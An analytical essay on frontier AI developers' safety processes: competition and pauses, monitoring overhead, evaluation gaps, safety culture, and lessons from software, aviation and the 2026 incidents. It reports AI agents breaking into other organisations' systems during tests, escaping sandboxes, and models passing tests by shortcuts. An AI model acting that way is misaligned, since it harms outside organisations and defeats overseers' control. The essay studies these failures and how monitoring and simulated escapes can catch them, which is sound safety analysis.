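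A company's fear of its own accidents can have the same effect. If it expects to lose more than 3, instead of 2, from its own carelessness, it does better by being careful whatever its competitor does. This may help explain why OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The Greek news site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that the delay had nothing to do with safety incidents.

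These cases count against the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company can slow down alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that this was true, at least without help from regulators. But the delays in these cases lasted days or weeks, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have required an indefinite halt.

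The table also shows a gap in Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. When A is careful and B is fast, each company loses 2 to accidents instead of 4, so one careful company still does some good. For a lone pause to do net harm, B would have to become more than twice as dangerous once A fell behind, perhaps because nobody at the frontier was doing good safety research any more. This could happen, but nobody seems to have measured how much one developer's presence at the frontier restrains the others.

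### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They also want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that without shared standards, more cautious companies would be at "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. They cite OpenAI's September pause as an example of caution that put the company at such a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

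This kind of solution suits the problem in the table because it changes what both companies can gain by being fast. But companies would have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Infocom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much better at solving problems. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

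OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it also doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the first check, on how well people can monitor the model. Unless companies can see whether their competitors comply, they will still be tempted to go fast. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's complaint that developers know too little about one another's practices. Anthropic's conditional promises have the same weakness. If two companies adopted them and neither could see what the other was doing, both could go fast without breaking a promise.

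### Time for testing

Figures for three OpenAI releases don't show whether testing has become shorter, because they measure different things. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4 in 2023, outside testing of GPT-4o took "several months" in 2024, and outsiders spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025. Developers could easily make testing times comparable by stating in each system card when testing began and ended and how long evaluators had the final version.

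There is better evidence that testing is slow relative to development. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes seven months and the company releases a model every three, the tested model is two generations old when the results arrive. An alarming result would then come too late to affect that model's release, and a reassuring one would be weak evidence about the newest model. More computing power wouldn't help much, because the people in the trial would still need time to do the laboratory work.

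Some developers reply that they learn about a model by releasing it in stages and watching how people use it, an approach called iterative deployment. Miles Brundage now regrets helping to spread this idea. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, Brundage accepts that some things can only be learned from experience but objects to releasing models with *known* flaws, which speeds up sales but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon answered that the approach had been a great success, and that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, developers will have learned this through iterative deployment. That may be true, but such a danger would also be a reason to change the approach now.

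### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

Constantin explains that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead because small programs called classifiers check the model's internal signals at every token, or fragment of text.

The 20% figure covers only computing, and apparently only for the work that OpenAI monitors in this way, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of its budget on safety. If monitored work makes up 40% of the company's computing, for example, the overhead across the company is 0.4 × 20% = 8%. It is also unclear what the 20% is a percentage of. Constantin calls it "a fifth of the machine", but overhead usually means an addition to the original work. In that case, monitoring 100 units of work takes 20 more units, which is 20/120, or about 17%, of the total.

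On the second reading, a training run of 100 days would take 120 on the same hardware. A competitor without such monitoring would finish each such run 20 days sooner, so the delay adds to competitive pressure. But OpenAI's explanation for not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face was that it had underestimated the model, not that monitoring took too much compute. Monitoring that used less compute would have helped only if it had made OpenAI willing to monitor models it thought harmless.

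According to Business Today, Brockman said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. This figure is a share of projects, not of money or staff, so one can't add it to the 20%.

### What tests can't yet show

A company with plenty of time and money may still be unable to test what matters. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised safety tests that ask a model one question and record whether it refuses. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from the paper in which a user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question seems harmless, but together they help the user prepare a romance scam. Anthropic therefore recommends simulated conversations in which the model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any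 point.

A single-question test can greatly understate the chance of a mistake in such a conversation. Suppose a model handles each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The test would measure a 5% failure rate, but the chance of at least one mistake over ten steps is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and we can't determine which from a single-question test.

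A high refusal rate may not be desirable. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but a person in distress may need sympathy and a way to reach human help. A model may also do well because it saw the questions in training or found a shortcut to passing. Developers often use other models to grade the answers, and these graders may approve a dangerous reply because it contains a warning. In a separate Anthropic test of how well models judge safety research proposals, a model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

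Gaps in the science of safety testing slow the transition because a built-in test can do little good if nobody knows what its result means. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and the next threshold, partly because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. That was reasonable, but it removed a rule that outsiders could have checked.

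However, immature science doesn't excuse every failure in safety assurance. In a 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into scientific disagreements, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to apply methods that experts already accept. They report, for instance, that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because what a model can do depends on its prompts, tools and connections to other systems. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Researchers may need years to develop better methods for anticipating misuse, but a company could at least start on such a list this month.

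### Safety culture and departures

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, Robinson argues that new rules won't be enough without a change of culture. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met had experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to use such expertise, plan slowly and build in several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems.

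Robinson's criticism is valuable because he knew the process from the inside and his main complaint is specific. OpenAI may employ safety engineers he never met, but it could settle the matter by saying how many it has. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices suited to the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement makes the complaint harder to dismiss as one man's grievance, though it isn't a formal reply from the company. In Patrick Hudson's terms, Robinson describes a calculative organisation, which has procedures and reports but lacks the habits that would make them reliable.

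Departures like his also test maturity, since a mature process shouldn't depend on particular people. OpenAI's next few safety reports should be as candid and detailed as those Robinson oversaw if the company has such a process, and noticeably worse if it relied mostly on him.

Thezvi also mentions that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the week Robinson resigned, but gives neither the reasons nor the company's account. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's culture, since they could have been retaliation for criticism or a response to breaking a rule that any employer would enforce. Colleagues who don't know the reason may still become more reluctant to speak up. A company often can't explain a dismissal publicly, but it could have someone outside management review the dismissal of anyone who had reported a safety problem.

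Reporting lines affect whether a warning leads to action. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, employees can report breaches anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of whom doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. These are good rules, but the chief executive and the same officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, and the board usually hears about it afterwards. The board must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. So in most cases, the person responsible for Anthropic's commercial success also helps decide whether the risk is acceptable.

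Based partly on conversations with staff, Thezvi thinks Anthropic works harder at safety culture than its competitors. But he has met employees who expect to muddle through because they think the company is better at "operational excellence" than others. That confidence is hard to justify after Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that its staff believed were closed.

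## Do more mature processes make developers safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest-rated safety processes in the industry, yet both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These break-ins don't prove the processes were useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The claim that maturity makes a developer safer means that the same company, with the same models and competitors, would do less harm if its processes were better.

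A more mature process makes a developer safer only if it finds dangers in time, someone acts on the findings, and the actions work. As an invented example, suppose a company finds 80% of dangers in time, acts on half of those, and chooses a correction that works 70% of the time. It then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of the accidents it would otherwise have. Finding every danger would raise this only to 35%, whereas acting on 90% of the findings would raise it to about 50%. A company can therefore gain little if it improves the wrong part of its process. It can also lose any safety it gained if it trusts the process so much that it takes bigger risks.

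### Software defects

Software offers a fairly direct test, because researchers can compare a company's level on the Capability Maturity Model with the defects in its products. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one large IT company. Higher maturity levels were associated with better quality. The more mature processes took extra effort, but they reduced repairs enough that products took less time and work overall. If frontier AI is similar, careful developers may fall less far behind careless ones than they fear. But a software company pays to repair many of its own defects, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people.

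*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, a later study by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, examined whether maturity prevents the most serious defects. It followed the development of one inventory system over twenty years, while the company building it rose from level 1 to level 5. The study covered 7,545 defects and counted a defect as severe if it stopped the system or broke an important function. Outside assessors rated the company's maturity, and the customer checked the severity ratings. The table shows the estimated share of defects found before delivery that were severe.

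| Type of project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Highly complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Ambiguous requirements | Little difference | Little difference |

Frontier AI is large and complex, which is where maturity helped most, but its requirements are often ambiguous, which is where it helped least. A programmer can check whether an inventory system subtracts ten boxes correctly. It is much harder to check whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon. (For defects that users found after delivery, maturity helped about as much whether or not the requirements were clear.)

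The study's main limitation is that it covers one company, whose maturity mostly rose over time, so better tools could explain some of the improvement. This is less of a concern because the company once fell back a level, and severe defects tended to be more common when its level was lower. The study also measures severe defects as a share of all defects, which can mislead. If a company finds 60 severe defects and 40 minor ones, and better testing then finds another 30 minor ones, the severe share falls from 60% to 46% without any reduction in severe defects. Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which total defects fell, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. But the papers may not be fully independent, because Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from a similar division of an IT company, possibly the same one.

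At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, less serious defects fell more than serious ones. Over nine years, the company's improvement programme cut the density of all defects to a sixth of its initial level, but that of critical and serious defects only to two fifths.

Companies also tend to improve several things at once, which makes the effect of maturity hard to isolate. Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, tried to do so in 161 projects and found that one extra level reduced development effort by 4% to 11%. That reduction is not direct evidence of fewer defects, let alone fewer disasters.

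### Accidents and safety management systems

The evidence on safety management systems is broader but mostly weaker. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, kept 37 of the 2,009 articles it started with. Of these, 23 concerned ordinary workplace injuries and only 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes. Sixteen of the 37 had the weakest design on the review's scale, measuring outcomes afterwards without a proper comparison. Only one was a randomised trial, and it didn't measure whether safety improved.

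Eighteen of the studies relied entirely on what people said about their own workplaces. An employee who likes the company may praise both its safety system and its safety record, and the two will then seem connected even if neither affects the other.

For workplace injuries, most of the studies with objective measures found some benefit, and two found significantly lower accident rates at certified companies, though the studies differed on which parts of the system helped. For rare catastrophes, Thomas found only four studies with objective measures. In one, a standard audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. A third, of offshore oil and gas, linked management commitment to fewer accidents.

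Thomas concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents, but also writes that even the latest research can't adequately answer the question. The second statement is probably the better guide for frontier AI, because the harms that safety frameworks address are much more like a plant explosion than a cut finger. He also mentions an earlier review, which found that accidents had fallen less than expected. Most practitioners still believed in "effective" management systems and concluded that companies hadn't adopted them. They may have been right, but if a system counts as effective only when it prevents accidents, no accident could be evidence that effective systems don't work.

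Stronger evidence has since come from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which used American injury data and certification records from 1995 to 2016. The study matched workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an occupational safety standard, with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have exaggerated the benefit. In frontier AI, the developers facing greater risks could instead be the ones with more detailed rules, because the companies with the most capable models have had the most reason to write them.

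Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* that certification also improved safety at 211 American manufacturers, with larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly linked. This agrees with the software results and is mildly encouraging for AI, though the study again concerns workers' safety.

A similar study of AI catastrophes is impossible. Suppose a typical developer has one severe accident every 100 years, and mature processes reduce the rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 35,000 company-years of data with mature processes and as many without. The twelve developers with published frameworks would take almost 6,000 years to accumulate that much data. Anyone arguing for mature processes therefore has to rely on more frequent events and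 on an understanding of how accidents happen.

Regulators haven't settled the matter in aviation either. The ATSB began its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* (2025) because several recent investigations had found significant problems in how airlines use safety management systems. The study aims to find common deficiencies, so its findings should eventually be more useful for explaining why a system fails than for estimating how often one works.

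### How a safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades, and a recent safety case for the aircraft should have identified it.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, blames the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, which drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. According to the passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed.

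*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the ministry accepted the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, remained open or without proper protection. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also found that, across the armed forces, consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and auditors checked the procedure more than the content.

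Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha inquiry had led to compulsory safety cases offshore, heard similar complaints in a later inquiry into a rail crash. One witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Maturity assessors could easily make the same mistake. On paper, the Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and a formal approval. An assessor who accepted documents as evidence would probably have placed the process at the "defined" stage, or even the "built in" stage.

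AI developers may find paperwork even more tempting, since their own models can write a long safety case in minutes. Long safety cases used to take effort to write, though even then their length didn't show that anyone had thought hard about a danger.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the Review. The government rejected the new name, but the name probably mattered less than who wrote the cases, since a company could write a complacent risk case too.

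### Boeing's safety system and culture

Commercial pressure can distort a safety argument, as Boeing's case shows. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked in a military tanker. That evidence may have been sound for the tanker, but the subsystem worked differently on the MAX in ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

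Boeing later had a company-wide safety management system, and in February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA reported on it. The panel found that the system's documents reflected international and FAA guidance, but that senior managers and other employees saw the safety culture differently. Procedures were complicated and kept changing, which left employees confused about their role. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still punish these engineers through decisions on pay and layoffs.

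These findings describe weaknesses but don't show that any of them caused a particular accident. They are useful because they distinguish the written system from how people use it. For example, an engineer may be independent on the organisation chart but still have good reason to approve a design because her manager sets her pay.

Passing a test can also become more important than what the test is for. Kroll and colleagues describe how this happened at Silicon Valley Bank. An internal test showed that rising interest rates would threaten the bank, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it responded to an alarming result by looking for a threshold that the result would meet.

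### Why culture can't be installed

Such failures lead many people, including some who have left AI developers, to call for a better safety culture. But a company can't add a culture the way it adds a monitor. Kroll and colleagues draw on sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system to be installed, and instead see it as the norms and power relations that determine which actions people consider possible. A company can tell junior staff that they may stop a test, but staff will find out whether the company meant it when someone first does so.

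Appointing an official critic has the same problem. In experiments on group decisions, a person assigned to argue the other side has had limited effect when the others knew the disagreement was only a role. The same could happen with OpenAI's written dissents to safety cases, which will be more useful if their writers actually doubt the case and have some power over the result. Kroll and colleagues add that the organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument again each time.

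Procedures still matter, because some of them, such as protection from retaliation and the power to stop work, can make it easier to behave honestly. In Canadian parliamentary testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness said the maturity of an organisation's culture "underpins" its safety management system. Culture and procedures probably develop together.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that arguments about an organisation's culture probably matter more for more capable AI systems, because people who can't see inside a powerful model depend more on the organisation around it. They criticise earlier work for implying that these arguments matter only for less capable systems. Their view seems right, although a good culture can't make up for a test that doesn't work.

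### Three explanations for the 2026 incidents

The incidents at the two highest-rated developers could mean that they noticed and disclosed more, that more capable models gave them more opportunities for accidents, or that their processes didn't work. A raw count of incidents is consistent with all three explanations. Suppose a developer discloses 10 incidents in one year and 40 in the next. The table shows three hypothetical versions of the second year.

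| | Agent tasks | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Actual incidents | Share found and disclosed | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year: better detection | 100,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Second year: more exposure | 800,000 | 0.5 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year: process failure | 100,000 | 4 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

If detection improved, the company disclosed four times as many incidents as before but had only half as many. If exposure grew, each task became safer, but the company gave its agents so many more tasks that total incidents quadrupled. In the last case, the safeguards failed to keep each task as safe as before. The 40 disclosures alone don't show whether the company deserves praise or blame.

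A developer could separate these explanations by publishing how many tasks its agents carried out, estimating how many incidents its monitors miss, and applying the same disclosure rule in both years. The task counts would preferably be grouped by length and access, since an hour with internet access offers more opportunities for harm than a short calculation. To estimate how many incidents its monitors miss, the developer could stage realistic ones without telling the people who watch for them. If they catch 40 of 50 staged incidents, they find about 80%, so 40 real detections suggest about 50 real incidents. If they catch only 5 of 50, the same 40 detections suggest about 400, but with so few staged incidents caught, the true number could plausibly lie anywhere between about 190 and 920.

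Even a rising rate of incidents per task wouldn't prove that the process had got worse, because a more capable model may attempt more actions. The developer could test this by running the same model on the same tasks with last year's safeguards and then with this year's. If the new safeguards stop more incidents, the process has improved, though perhaps not enough.

Developers haven't published enough information to divide the 2026 incidents between the three explanations, but all three probably contributed. OpenAI found some old cases only later, which is consistent with better detection, and its agents had become much better at hacking. But better detection alone can't explain the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI recognised its own role. OpenAI's staff had also traced an earlier warning to the test and let the test continue, which is direct evidence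 that a process failed, whether or not the total number of incidents rose.

It is weaker evidence about the value of high scores, because the ratings mostly measured documents and disclosure, and the two top-rated companies also build some of the most capable models. A low-scoring company that reports no incidents may have safer models, or it may have fewer monitors or be less willing to publish. If every disclosed incident lowered a company's rating, companies would have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

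### When the first accident can't be undone

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still change what they do. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and other airlines changed their practices. Improving a safety process after the first severe AI accident would be too late if that accident killed most people or left them permanently unable to control AI systems.

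Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an irreversible accident is 5% a year. If developers learn only from severe accidents, the chance stays at 5% until one happens, and the total risk over 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If they learn enough from smaller failures to cut the yearly chance by a fifth each year, the total falls to about 22%. Much of that remaining risk comes in the first years, so a developer that starts from a dangerous position can't rely on improving gradually.

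The usual reply is that near misses and simulated failures can take the place of accidents. Kroll and colleagues give this some support, finding that people often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but didn't act on them. Engineers had warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold, and Nimrod aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical disasters caused by future AI because they think it draws attention away from real systems. But people who worry about such disasters can still accept their advice to act on known weaknesses.

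Near misses are a substitute only if they share causes with the accident a developer wants to prevent. The study in Thomas's review that found no relationship between everyday safety and catastrophes is a reason to doubt that they do. A developer could greatly reduce rude answers without learning anything about how an agent might escape its control. An agent getting out of a sandbox is a much better near miss, because many paths to a larger disaster would include an escape.

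People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how, before the *Challenger* disaster, an abnormal condition came to seem acceptable because nothing terrible had followed. The Nimrod's fuel leaks came to seem acceptable in the same way. Each harmless escape by an AI agent could likewise make the next one seem less alarming, unless the developer has decided in advance to stop work after any escape.

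A developer can simulate failures before anything goes wrong. For example, it can tell one team to help an agent escape, then see whether another team notices and whether anyone stops the run. This tests people and procedures as well as the model. But a simulation includes only failures that someone has thought of, and the model may recognise it as an exercise. Simulations are therefore better at exposing a weak process than at proving that a strong one would prevent the first severe accident.
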